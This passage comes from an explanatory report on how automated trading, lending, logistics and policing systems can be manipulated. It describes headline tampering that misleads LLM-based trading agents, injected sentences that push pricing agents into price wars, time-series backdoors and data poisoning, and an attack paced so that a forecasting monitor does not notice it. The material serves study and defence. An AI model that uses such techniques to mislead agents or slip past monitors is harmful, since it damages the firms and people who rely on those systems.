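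The simulated trading system started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. One model forecast prices, and a language model called FinBERT classified each headline as good or bad news for the company. Without an attack, the system made 19.2% over the 14 months. The attacker could alter the headlines about one company on one day, in ways a human reader would not see. One method replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the software no longer recognised the company. The other hid negative words in the page's code.

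Rizvani and colleagues repeated the simulation for each stock and each day with news. The altered letters stopped the software from matching headlines to the right company in 99% of cases and reduced the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average. The hidden words made the software classify good news as bad, or the reverse, in 66% of headlines and reduced the return by 3.2 points on average. With either method, the largest reduction was 17.7 points, from an attack on headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, which would still have left the system with a profit of about 1.5%. These returns cover the full 14 months, although the study's summary describes them as annual.

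A single day's headlines can have such a large effect because changing one trade changes how much money is available for later ones. Some attacks raised the return instead, by up to 4.6 points. Altering the letters has the same effect as a news feed losing one company's headlines for a day. If the portfolio is this sensitive to a missing day of news, an ordinary technical fault could lose just as much money, and the owner would struggle to distinguish it from an attack.

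The system's losses varied with the language model. With OpenAI's o3 in place of FinBERT, the altered letters reduced the return by only 0.5 points on average, but the return without an attack was also lower, at 16.8%. On these figures, FinBERT earns 2.4 points more in normal conditions, but an attack reduces its return by about 3.2 points more, so o3 would be better only if the chance of one such attack in 14 months exceeded roughly three in four. The comparison between models needs some caution because, for all nine other models tested, the reported share of days affected matches, to within rounding, the fall in the share of headlines recognised. Such close agreement between two separate measurements would be surprising.

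This attacker needs more access than one who can only post, because the altered headline has to reach the trading system intact. A dishonest editor or someone who intercepts the feed could make that happen. Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside a major news vendor unlikely, and they do not know whether vendors clean their headlines. They found that none of four popular programs for collecting web pages corrects look-alike letters, and only one removes hidden text. They also surveyed finance professionals they had approached themselves. Of the 27 who answered, a small sample, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong automated trade.

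Misinformation was less effective in *AutoRedTrader* (2026), which used a program to generate misleading text about Bitcoin and improve it with feedback from the targeted agent. Wang and Saxena report a 27% success rate. The attack was weaker when the agent also saw past price data, which fits their finding that false claims work best when nothing in the input contradicts them.

### Tampering inside the trading system

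*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared fake news with attacks inside the operator's own system. Each agent had $5,000 to trade about 100 US stocks in a simulation of one October, without trading costs. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, and a "procedural" agent followed a fixed sequence. The table shows the total return for the month without and with each attack.

| What the attack changed | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
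|---|---|---|
| News and social media posts | 11.59% → 5.26% | No matching clean run; 5.83% under attack |
| The agent's instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| The stored record of its trades | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| The current holdings reported to it | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The 61% loss came from a false report of the procedural agent's own holdings, not from fake news. The attack made it appear that the agent always owned a certain amount of stock, so it kept selling. Because the system allowed it to sell shares it did not own, it built up a huge bet against a rising market. The adaptive agent received the opposite false report, that it owned none of a particular stock, and kept buying. It ended the month with a higher return than before, but with more of its money in a single company.

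The fake news more than halved the adaptive agent's return, although the agent still made money. Results from a single month can be misleading, however. Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.83% return under fake news as close to its clean return, but its clean return in the other tests was about 0.9%, so either the fake news helped the agent or the runs are not comparable.

Yan and colleagues did far more damage by rewriting the agent's actual instructions than Wang and Saxena did in their experiment by placing competing instructions in the news. The attacker's level of access explains the difference, because rewriting the agent's instructions takes an insider or a break-in.

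### Loan applications and payments

Most credit and fraud models read a row of figures and categories rather than a headline. The applicant supplies some of these, such as income and the purpose of the loan. The lender or a credit bureau supplies others, such as missed payments. A realistic test of such a model should change only what an applicant or payer can change. If f(x) is the estimated risk for an application x, and t is the lender's limit, the attacker looks for the cheapest version x′ such that

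f(x′) < t, with x′ among the applications this person could plausibly submit

The applicant from earlier has an estimated risk of 5.4%, just over the bank's limit of 5%. Many scoring models add up points on a scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the estimated risk. The applicant's log-odds are −2.86 and the limit is −2.94, so they need to fall by 0.08. Suppose each extra $100 of monthly income lowers the log-odds by 0.02. Claiming another $500 lowers them by 0.10, which brings the estimated risk down to 4.9% and gets the loan approved. If the bank doesn't check incomes, the applicant can claim the extra $500 without earning it. To get the same result from the debts on a credit file, the applicant would have to pay some of them off, which might make the loan safer.

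Experiments with images show how easily tiny changes can fool a model, but the reason does not carry over to a loan application. A small colour picture, 224 pixels on each side, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An attacker can change each one slightly in whichever direction helps. In a simple model that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, changing every number by an amount ε can move the total by

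ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In an image made up of 150,528 numbers, thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. A loan applicant may control only three or four fields, so at least one of them usually has to change enough for a person to notice before the decision changes.

The fields must also hold possible values and be consistent with one another. The number of children has to be a whole number, and the monthly instalment has to match the size, interest rate and length of the loan. Splitting a large payment into ten smaller ones makes each amount look more ordinary, but it also raises the number of payments in the past day, which the bank may calculate too. An experiment that changes the amount but not the count therefore tests a customer record that could not occur.

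Many credit and fraud models consist of decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether income is above $3,000 a month. A change in income from $2,700 to $2,900 may do nothing, while a change from $2,990 to $3,010 moves the score abruptly. Many attacks on image models rely on the score changing smoothly as the input changes, so they do not work directly on decision trees. But someone who can submit many applications may find the thresholds by trial and error.

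Tables also have advantages for an attacker. Nobody may ever look at a row of data, so a false entry may not have to look normal to a person, as an altered picture does. Even if someone does look, a false job title can be an ordinary one. If a supplier has planted a backdoor in the model, the backdoor's trigger could also be an ordinary value in a field that the applicant fills in.

A success rate for such an attack therefore means little without a list of the fields the attacker could change and the checks that follow the model's decision. Suppose false entries turn 60% of a model's refusals into approvals, but the bank then asks for documents and catches 70% of these applicants. If fooling the model and passing the document check are independent, only 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of attempts succeed, whereas a test of the model alone would give a success rate of 60%.

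The attempts to fool ID.me with wigs and masks suggest that crude methods will be common. Payment fraudsters also learn quickly whether an attempt has worked, because the payment either goes through or is blocked. The company, however, may wait weeks for a customer to report the fraud, and in that time the fraudster can try again and reuse the methods that work.

Lenders that use language models to read documents or news introduce the weakness that Wang and Saxena found in trading agents. Wang and Saxena suggest that the problem affects other fields where agents act on unverified content, but they tested only trading. A loan application usually moves more slowly than a trade, so the lender has more time to call an employer or find a second source.

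### Many firms, one model

One false news item can do more harm when many firms use similar software. Wang and Saxena argue that human traders have usually disagreed about news, so some bought while others sold. Thousands of agents that read the same feeds through a few language models might instead place the same order within seconds. Other programs could treat the sudden price movement as a real trend and trade on it. Orders near the end of the day could also distort the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings. The experiment followed one account at a time, so it did not measure these effects, and nobody knows how many agents such an attack would need.

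A mixture of models would make it less likely that all agents trade on a false item at once, though it would not change the average amount traded. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 62% chance of acting on a false item, with an order of $16,000. If they are exact copies that always react alike, there is a 62% chance that all of them trade, for a total of $16 million, and a 38% chance that none do. If they are different models that react independently, about 620 of them trade, for a total of $9.9 million, and the number will rarely differ by more than 30.

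Real models fall between these cases. When Wang and Saxena tested 12 of their strongest fake items on four models from three companies, the success rates ranged from 46% to 72%. Buying a model from a different company may therefore not give a firm much independence, especially if the model uses the same news.

In lending, a shared model can also hide the error. Nurses whom one bank wrongly refuses can borrow from another, and their repayments there could eventually show that the first bank was wrong. If every lender buys its scores from the same supplier, they all refuse the nurses, and nobody sees them repay. A bank that compared its refusal rates with those of its competitors would find nothing unusual.

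## How could systems that forecast demand and route goods be manipulated?

Manipulation in logistics tends to leave physical evidence, although the sales figures alone may not show it. A shop with a wrong forecast can count the stock left on its shelves, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses loans to nurses never sees the repayments that would have shown its mistake.

A retailer's planning software typically starts by forecasting how many units each warehouse will sell in the coming week. It then orders enough to cover the forecast and maintain a reserve, called safety stock, in case demand is unexpectedly high. Finally, a routing program assigns the goods to lorries and chooses their stops. The orders depend on the forecast, and the routes depend on the orders, so an adversary who can bias the forecast can distort both without tampering with them directly.

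### A forecast that is 3% low

Suppose customers want exactly 1,000 units every week, the forecast is 970, and the warehouse starts with a safety stock of 120. The software orders what it forecasts and never corrects for past errors. The reserve shrinks by 30 units a week:

stock after n weeks = 120 − 30 × n

If a warehouse needs 1,000 units a week and the forecast is 3% too low, its spare stock runs out after four weeks. From the fifth week it has only 970 units to sell, and customers who want the other 30 go without. If the forecast were 3% too high instead, 30 unsold units would pile up each week, or 1,560 in a year. The extra units can also affect the routes. If a lorry holds 500 units, an order of 1,000 needs two lorries, but an order of 1,030 needs three.

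The error is visible in the sales figures for the first four weeks, when sales exceed the forecast by 30 units every week. Software could use this feedback to correct itself. If it raised its later forecasts by half of each week's error, the errors would shrink from 30 to 15 to 7.5 and so on, adding up to 60 units. That would use only half the safety stock, so nobody would go without. To keep the shortfall at 30, an adversary would have to lower the uncorrected forecast by another 15 units every week.

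Once the reserve is gone, however, the warehouse can sell only the 970 units it has, so the forecast appears accurate. Software retrained on these sales will estimate demand at 970. If the adversary's bias then takes off another 3%, the next forecast is 941. The firm can still find the error if it records the orders it could not fill or how long shelves were empty.

### Experiments on forecasts

Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, simulated a supermarket that used 70 days of sales to decide how much of one product to stock for a coming weekend. The best order was 136 units based on the true figures. An attacker who could falsify the last three weeks of sales reduced the order to 116. Naveiro calls this a 20% cut, but it is about 15%.

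The supermarket had a monitor to catch such changes. Each day, the monitor divided the probability that the forecasting model had given to that day's sales by the probability under an alternative model. A ratio H below 1 means that the alternative predicted the day better. The monitor kept a running score V:

V today = H today × min(1, V yesterday)

This lets a run of slightly surprising days add up. Five days with a ratio of 0.7 lower the score from 1 to 0.17, and a score below a set threshold triggers an alarm.

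An attack designed only to keep the changes small reduced the order to 116 but would have set off the monitor. A second attack, designed to keep V high, also reduced the order to 116, and V stayed close to the values it took on the true data. The timing of the changes mattered more than their size for staying hidden, because the second attack lowered the sales figures gradually over three weekends and the model adapted to each fall before the next.

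The attacker in Naveiro's simulation knew the model, the supermarket's costs and the sales data, as an insider might. The simulation also treated sales as equal to demand. It stopped once the order was placed, whereas staff in a real shop might have noticed an empty shelf that weekend.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) showed that an attacker with little knowledge of the model could push forecasts of electricity demand up or down. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examined price forecasts that help factories decide when to use power, and found that forecast errors grew with the strength of the tampering. The study put the strongest tampering that would go unnoticed at 0.1, on a scale where 1.0 was an extreme attack. That limit is a judgement based on comparing the altered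 inputs with the originals, so an automatic monitor might detect more or less.

A forecasting model can also contain a backdoor. *TimeGuard* (2026) identifies BackTime (2024) as the first such attack. According to *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), a BackTime attacker poisons a dataset that other organisations use to train models, for example to forecast traffic. A trigger pattern in the recent data is then meant to make the model forecast whatever the attacker chose. *BadTime* (2025) extended the idea to longer forecasts, but *TimeGuard* objects that this attack requires control over all the input variables. A retailer's sales, weather data and fuel prices would normally come from different sources, so few attackers could alter them all.

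### Agents that set prices and trade

Some firms may let language models set their prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which two or three competing firms did this. One firm, the attacker, could add a sentence to the market data that a rival's agent read. The most damaging sentences contained no figures or instructions. One described demand as weakening, although demand had not changed and the agent had been given the numbers that determined it.

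Lee and Park measured the result with a profit index, averaged over the firms:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the firms make the profits expected under ordinary competition, and 1 means they make as much as they would by setting prices together. With two firms using GPT-4o, the gloomy sentence lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88. Under the study's demand formula, profits reach zero at about −1.95, so the firms made almost no profit. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the index fell from 0.72 to −0.41.

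The damage spread because the firms responded to each other's prices. In two-firm markets, the attacker's own price moved 83% to 99% as far as the target's, so the attack would probably have hurt the attacker's profits too. It would make more sense for a firm that could outlast its rival in a price war.

In tests on three smaller models, neutral sentences had much less effect than the gloomy one, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. Deleting the commentary brought the index back to 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Haiku. Price limits, such as a ban on selling below cost, worked less well and left Haiku worse off than it was with no defence. But a firm that deletes all commentary also loses true warnings about demand. Lee and Park do not claim that competitors are using this attack in real markets.

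A shared record of transactions can help agents reject some lies. In the trading simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), an early set of false claims had little effect because honest agents trusted the public ledger instead. The most effective attack cited real trades from the ledger and added invented claims about the traders' intentions, which the ledger could not verify. It also flooded honest agents with large trade offers to waste their capacity. Together, these tactics reduced the benefit honest agents got from trading by 13.3%.

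### False ship positions

The best-documented manipulation of logistics data outside the laboratory involves ships' positions. Large ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, speed and satellite-derived position. Banks and insurers use this data to check where a ship has been. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals, while *spoofing* replaces them with false ones, so the ship's receiver calculates a wrong position and AIS broadcasts it. A crew can also falsify the broadcast directly.

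Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, examined AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its earlier movement and flagged reports that were more than 5 km off, lay on land or implied a speed above 60 knots. They found 31 zones where this happened to many ships at once, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing, and 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels. The count is a minimum because the method misses interference with a single ship and shifts of less than 5 km, which a crew would be least likely to notice.

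The problem has since grown around the Persian Gulf. Nearly 970 ships a day reported interference in the Strait of Hormuz after fighting began on 13 June 2025, according to gCaptain. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites a count by the shipping-data company Windward of more than 1,100 ships disrupted on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted only 655 affected ships by 3 March, so the firms evidently count differently. *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (Dagens PS, 2026) reports that a measuring station on Bornholm, in the Baltic, had recorded 30 cases by the time of publication, compared with 16 in all of 2025.

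The clearest effect on automated decisions is in sanctions screening. Between 13 and 24 June 2025, Windward recorded more than 12,000 spoofing incidents on over 3,000 vessels. For 97% of those vessels, the false position was on land, which created false port calls in Iran and set off screening alerts. Windward (2026) also counted 3.35 million false meetings between ships after the Iran war began. Screening systems check for such meetings because ships can transfer sanctioned oil at sea. Windward sells services that check ship data, so it has an interest in showing that the data is unreliable.

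A false alert might also stop a payment. In NewsInfo's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением*, the head of the company Privateer says a bank froze a tanker's transactions for 45 days after spoofing moved the ship's reported position to Iran's Kharg Island. The account doesn't identify the ship or the bank, and nobody has confirmed it.

Armed forces use most of this interference against drones and missiles, and merchant ships are affected incidentally. But it can also help people who want to deceive the screening systems. *When red flags change meaning*, an analysis by the consultancy HKA, argues that a system that treats every anomaly alike will hold up legitimate trade and miss subtler signs of evasion. If a bank responds to thousands of false alerts by making its system less sensitive, a tanker that really did call at Kharg Island is more likely to pass the screening.

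Some crews broadcast false positions themselves. In July 2025, the tanker *Skipper* reported a track towards Iraqi waters while it was apparently at Kharg Island, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). SkyTruth compares reported tracks with satellite radar images, where a 333-metre ship should be easy to see. This deliberate error favours the crew, but it falsifies only one ship's record and does not change the screening model.

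The physical consequences are harder to establish. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues attribute this to spoofing, and found the same pattern of false positions there five months earlier. In June 2025 the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in an area of heavy interference, but gCaptain's *Oil tankers pass through the Strait of Hormuz* reports that the collision was attributed to navigational error. False positions could plausibly affect delivery forecasts or stock orders, since forecasting and ordering software may use arrival times based on AIS, but no such effect was documented in the incidents above.

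### Fake traffic jams

Navigation apps estimate traffic partly from the movement of their users' phones, which an adversary can imitate. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video in which he pulled a handcart of 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps marked nearly empty streets as congested. The video does not establish how many drivers the app rerouted.

Suppose a routing program simply averages the speeds of all phones on a road. Ten real drivers are travelling at 50 km/h, and an adversary adds 40 phones that appear to move at 5 km/h. The average becomes

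(10 × 50 + 40 × 5) ÷ 50 = 14 km/h

and the program sends a delivery firm's lorries by another road. If the usual trip takes 30 minutes and the detour takes 34, the firm loses four minutes on each trip. The arrival times will not reveal the error, because the program predicted 34 minutes and the lorries took 34. As more real drivers avoid the road, the false phones also make up a larger share of those on it. The firm could find out by sending an occasional lorry the usual way.

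### Counting the goods

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of someone secretly poisoning a logistics model. The false ship positions, often wrong by many kilometres, corrupted the data going into systems, and the experiments on forecasts and prices took place in simulations. A small bias in a real firm's forecast could look like ordinary bad planning, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

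Such a bias would still be easier to find than one in lending. A warehouse can count its stock every week, while the bank must wait twelve months to know that a loan was good. A delivery note shows how many units arrived, and a customer who receives nothing will probably complain. These checks don't depend on the forecasting software, so they would not repeat its error, as a second computer infected with fast16 could. Police cannot count crimes the way a warehouse counts stock, and their records depend partly on where officers go.

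A firm cannot tell from a stock count alone why goods are missing. If 30 units are missing, somebody may have stolen them, a supplier may have delivered too few, or a clerk may have entered the wrong number. If a biased forecast is the problem, the stock matches the records but the firm keeps ordering too little. To detect the bias, the firm has to compare its forecasts with what customers wanted, including the orders it could not fill. It would then need to trace the error back through the data to learn whether anyone had caused it deliberately.

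## How could systems that direct policing be manipulated?

Police forces know about crime mainly from what residents report and what officers find. Software that directs police work learns from records of both, so anyone who can add false records, or keep true ones out, may be able to influence where officers go and whom they watch.

Place-based prediction estimates where crime is likely, so that a force can send patrols there. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe PredPol, a well-known program of this kind, which treats crimes like earthquakes that may have aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the estimate for its area, and the effect fades as the days pass:

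estimated rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ sets how much each crime adds in total, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. PredPol uses no other facts about an area, so a false record counts as much as a true one from the same day.

Person-based systems instead score individuals, for example on their risk of being involved in a shooting. Police staff also use language models to search for intelligence and draft reports.

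Police have stopped using some of the best-known predictive systems. In 2019 Chicago dropped its Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, and in 2020 Los Angeles dropped PredPol. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking took over part of its business. Police forces disclose little about such software, so it is hard to tell how many still use it in 2026.

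### Patrols that create new records

Ensign and colleagues used an urn model from probability theory to study place-based prediction. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random and patrols the area it stands for. If 60% of the balls are red, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A.
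2. The officer puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime that day, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was.
4. The next morning the officer draws again from the new contents.

The officer learns nothing about the area that went without a patrol. Suppose that both areas have the same amount of crime and that each starts with 10 records. Ensign and colleagues use an earlier mathematical result to show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, a distribution over shares between 0 and 1, with the two starting numbers as its parameters. The average of that distribution is

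10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 50%

A single city can end up well away from 50%, because a few chance finds of crime in one area attract more patrols, which find more crime. The standard deviation is about 11 percentage points.

Now suppose somebody adds five false records to A before the first patrol. The average becomes

15 ÷ (15 + 10) = 60%

Later patrols do not reduce this average. The next crime the officer finds has a 60% chance of being in A, which would raise A's share to 16 in 26, and a 40% chance of being in B, which would lower A's share to 15 in 26. A's average share is therefore still 60%. On average, B has lost a fifth of its patrols, which could benefit a burglar who works there.

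Every record after the first five is true, so an audit of recent records would find nothing wrong. The forecasts would also look accurate, because an officer who spends 60% of their time in A makes about 60% of their finds there. The force could notice that a patrol in A finds no more crime than one in B. But that would not prove manipulation, since A would end up with at least 60% of patrols in about 19% of cases even if all the records were true.

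An adversary needs far more false records once the system has many real ones. If each area has 1,000 records, it takes 500 false ones to give A an expected 60%. Fewer are needed when the software is new or uses only records from a short recent period.

### When one area has slightly more crime

Ensign and colleagues prove that if two areas have different crime rates, the urn model eventually sends all patrols to the area with more crime, however small the difference. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, then B should get 11 ÷ 21, or 52.4%, of patrols, but its share moves towards 100%.

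In theory, then, false records in A make no difference in the end. In practice the end may be a long way off. Ignoring chance, when A's records multiply by a factor g, B's multiply by about g to the power of 1.1, because each visit to B is 1.1 times as likely to add a record. If A starts with 15 records, five of them false, and B with 10, the two draw level when

15 × g = 10 × g^1.1

which gives g = 1.5^10, or about 58. Each area then has about 865 records, after some 16,000 patrols. With one patrol a day, that would take more than 40 years. A larger force would get there sooner, but five early records could still outweigh a real difference in crime for as long as anyone used the program.

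The runaway effect appears much faster when the differences are larger. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols using police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. Between the two areas with the most records, estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the urn ended up sending all of them there, even though old records were removed at a rate of 1% a day. They also ran PredPol itself for a simulated year, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days. Its recommendations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

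The real police records were skewed before the simulation began. The area with the most records had 609, 87 times as many as the seven in a randomly chosen area, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area. The drug-use estimates came from health surveys and have errors of their own, but a gap that large makes the police records a poor measure of drug use.

### Correcting for where officers go

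Ensign and colleagues propose throwing away some of the crimes that officers find, and more of them in areas with many patrols. Suppose that A and B have equal crime, that A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, and that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time. Officers then find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If A gets 90% of patrols, the force discards 90% of the finds from A and 10% of those from B:

90 × 0.1 = 9 and 10 × 0.9 = 9

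The records the filter keeps now reflect equal crime. In the example with five false records, A's expected share would fall from 60% to about 53% once officers had found 100 crimes. The filter changes only the records that go into the software, so a police force could use it without seeing the program's code. In the Oakland simulation, PredPol's recommendations with the filter fluctuated widely around the right share.

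The correction assumes that officers' finds are genuine, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work otherwise. It can even increase the effect of a steady supply of false records, because it leaves fewer true ones to outweigh them. If a dishonest officer files five false finds in B during those 1,000 patrols, B's share of new records rises from 10% to about 14% without the correction, and from 50% to 60% with it.

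Reports from residents also help, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, if reports and crimes found by officers are weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. Reports would also gradually cancel the effect of five old false records. In the Oakland simulation, however, reports reduced the error without removing it, even though the team generously assumed that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

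An adversary can break that assumption with a telephone. Suppose that A and B have the same crime, and hoax callers raise the number of reports from A by half. The formula then gives A a long-run share of

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 60%

The crimes that officers find do not correct this, although they count for half of the weighting. Officers find crime at the same rate per visit in both areas, so each area's total is proportional to the number of visits it gets. The callers have to keep calling, because once they stop, genuine reports bring the share back towards 50%.

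### Records that police have altered or misclassified

Police forces have produced misleading records on a large scale. The Los Angeles Times' *Times Investigation* (2014) found that the city's police had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year to September 2013, including hundreds of stabbings, beatings and robberies. Police recorded one beating as a simple assault, which the city leaves out of its tally of serious crime, although the attacker used a weapon, caused serious injuries and received six years in prison.

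Almost all the errors were downgrades, according to KABC's *LAPD misclassified 1000+ crime statistics in 2012-13* (2014). WitnessLA's *LAPD Misreports 1200 Violent Crimes as Minor Crimes, Says LA Times Investigation* quotes the LA Times's estimate that correct records would have shown almost 14% more aggravated assaults and nearly 7% more violent crime overall.

A year later the newspaper used these cases to train a program that picked out serious assaults by key words in records from 2005 to the autumn of 2012. Reporters checked a sample of the results. Westside Today's *14,000 serious assaults misclassified as minor offenses by LAPD* (2015) reports the estimated total and adds that the true number of serious assaults was 16% higher than the official one.

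The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015) reports that the number of errors stayed roughly the same from year to year, so the official figures still gave the right percentage changes. A drift detector that compared each year with the one before would have missed the errors. Comparing assaults with homicides and shootings, which the newspaper considered harder to misclassify, would work better.

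The errors benefited a department that officials and the public judged by its crime figures, but that does not prove that anyone intended them. When senior officers saw the findings, they acknowledged that the department makes errors. The effect on patrols is even less certain, because Los Angeles began testing PredPol's method only towards the end of the period the newspaper examined. Downgrades also affect such software's predictions only if it treats serious and minor crimes differently and some areas have more downgrades than others. For example, if two areas have 100 serious assaults each and 14 are downgraded in both, each area still has half the total. If 20 are downgraded in one area and none in the other, the first area's share drops to 80 in 180, or 44%.

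In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for links between predictive systems and "dirty data", their term for records that police forces produced during documented periods of flawed, racially biased or unlawful policing. In an earlier draft, they included falsified reports, planted evidence and systematic data manipulation among these practices. Their concern is broader than fraud. Even an accurate record of an unlawful search may lead software to treat the area as needing more searches.

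In four jurisdictions, the researchers could not establish a direct connection between the records and a predictive system. Richardson attributed this to a lack of transparency, either about which data police departments shared or about the software itself, according to MuckRock's *Predictive policing in DOJ-cited jurisdictions is bad policy, AI Now says*. Even a proven connection would show only that bad records could reach the software. To measure the effect, someone would have to run the same program on the original and the corrected records and compare where it sent officers. Neither this study nor the newspaper's work establishes that altered records misdirected a predictive system.

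### Poisoning a risk score against one group

A person-based score offers an adversary a way to harm a whole group by changing a small part of the data. Suppose a force has records on 10,000 people it once arrested, and that it arrested 2,500 of them again within two years. The score is simply the rearrest rate among people from the same district, and the force treats anybody with a score above 33% as high risk. One district has 1,000 people on record and 300 rearrests, so its residents score 30%. An insider then changes 50 of the district's records from "not rearrested" to "rearrested":

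(300 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 35%

The insider has altered 0.5% of the data, and everyone from the district now counts as high risk. The rate for the whole database has risen only from 25% to 25.5%, so someone watching the overall rate might notice nothing unusual. This is subpopulation poisoning, one of the categories in the NIST taxonomy. A real score would combine many facts about a person, which would make the attack harder to plan and its effect less clear-cut. Researchers have carried out such attacks on copies of the COMPAS records, but these laboratory tests don't show that anyone has poisoned a score in use.

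Anyone who compared the labels with arrest records would find the 50 false ones. But the force could produce the same score without falsifying anything, because the score predicts arrests, not crimes, and the police make the arrests. If officers watched the district more closely and made 50 arrests that they would not have made elsewhere, every label would be true and the score would still rise to 35%. Unlike a lender, whose borrowers decide whether to repay, a police force that uses the score also creates the outcomes that appear to confirm it.

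### The match that never took place

In the autumn of 2025, false information from a language model entered the work of a British police force. As far as anyone has established, this was an error rather than an attack. But several official inquiries have traced where the information went, so the case can help in judging how far planted information might spread.

West Midlands Police were assessing the risk of a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, decided to exclude Maccabi's fans. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider the decision on 24 October. The report referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in November 2023 that never took place. Sir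 Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated the report. He writes in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that an interviewee from the force said the match had come from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, says that false information from Copilot led to the ban. The dates do not support this for the West Ham match, which appeared in the report a week after the decision, but other false claims may have played a part. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, found that a police commander's letter to the group on 10 October contained doubtful claims, some from an AI search, about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Cooke notes that officers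 did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but thinks the commanders would have had them in mind.

The report bypassed checks that might have caught the errors. Some of its contents had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. One officer told Cooke that the force then based its main media messages on the report. On 1 December the chief constable told MPs that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. He corrected this in a letter six days later.

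The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the chief constable had not intentionally misled it, because his staff had not told him about Copilot. The evidence also suggests that they used it without authorisation, so a list of the force's approved software would not have warned him. The force later suspended the tool, according to the OECD summary. He retired in January (Jacques, 2026, *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*). In August, the police watchdog announced that it was investigating him and four others, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings (IOPC, 2026). It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

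The invented match was the easiest error to find, since anyone could check it against a fixture list. Cooke found seven other inaccuracies in the report, most of which exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam or the Maccabi fans' part in it. For example, the report claimed that the fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but Dutch police told Cooke that the only person thrown in was a Maccabi fan. An officer had also disposed of his handwritten notes of a call with the Dutch police, so nobody could establish exactly what they had said.

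Cooke attributed this lean to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and found no sign of malign intent. This differs from automation bias, in which people trust a recommendation because a machine produced it. An adversary could exploit either bias. Someone who wanted the fans banned could have published a false account of the violence in Amsterdam for an AI assistant to find. It would have fitted what the officers already believed, and anyone who checked it would have found a source, unlike with the West Ham match.

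## Why can a small systematic error stay hidden in the results?

A small systematic error in a bank's scores produces no single false statement that someone could check. Each loan that goes bad looks like an ordinary bad loan, so the bank can find the error only by comparing the total number of bad loans, across many loans, with the number it expected.

Suppose 3.0% of the bank's borrowers used to default, and a manipulation raises the rate to 3.3%. The bank compares the loans it made before the change with those it made afterwards. Two periods always differ a little by chance, so the bank sets its alarm to go off in only 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. It also wants an 80% chance of catching the change if it is real. The number of loans it needs in each period is then

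n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

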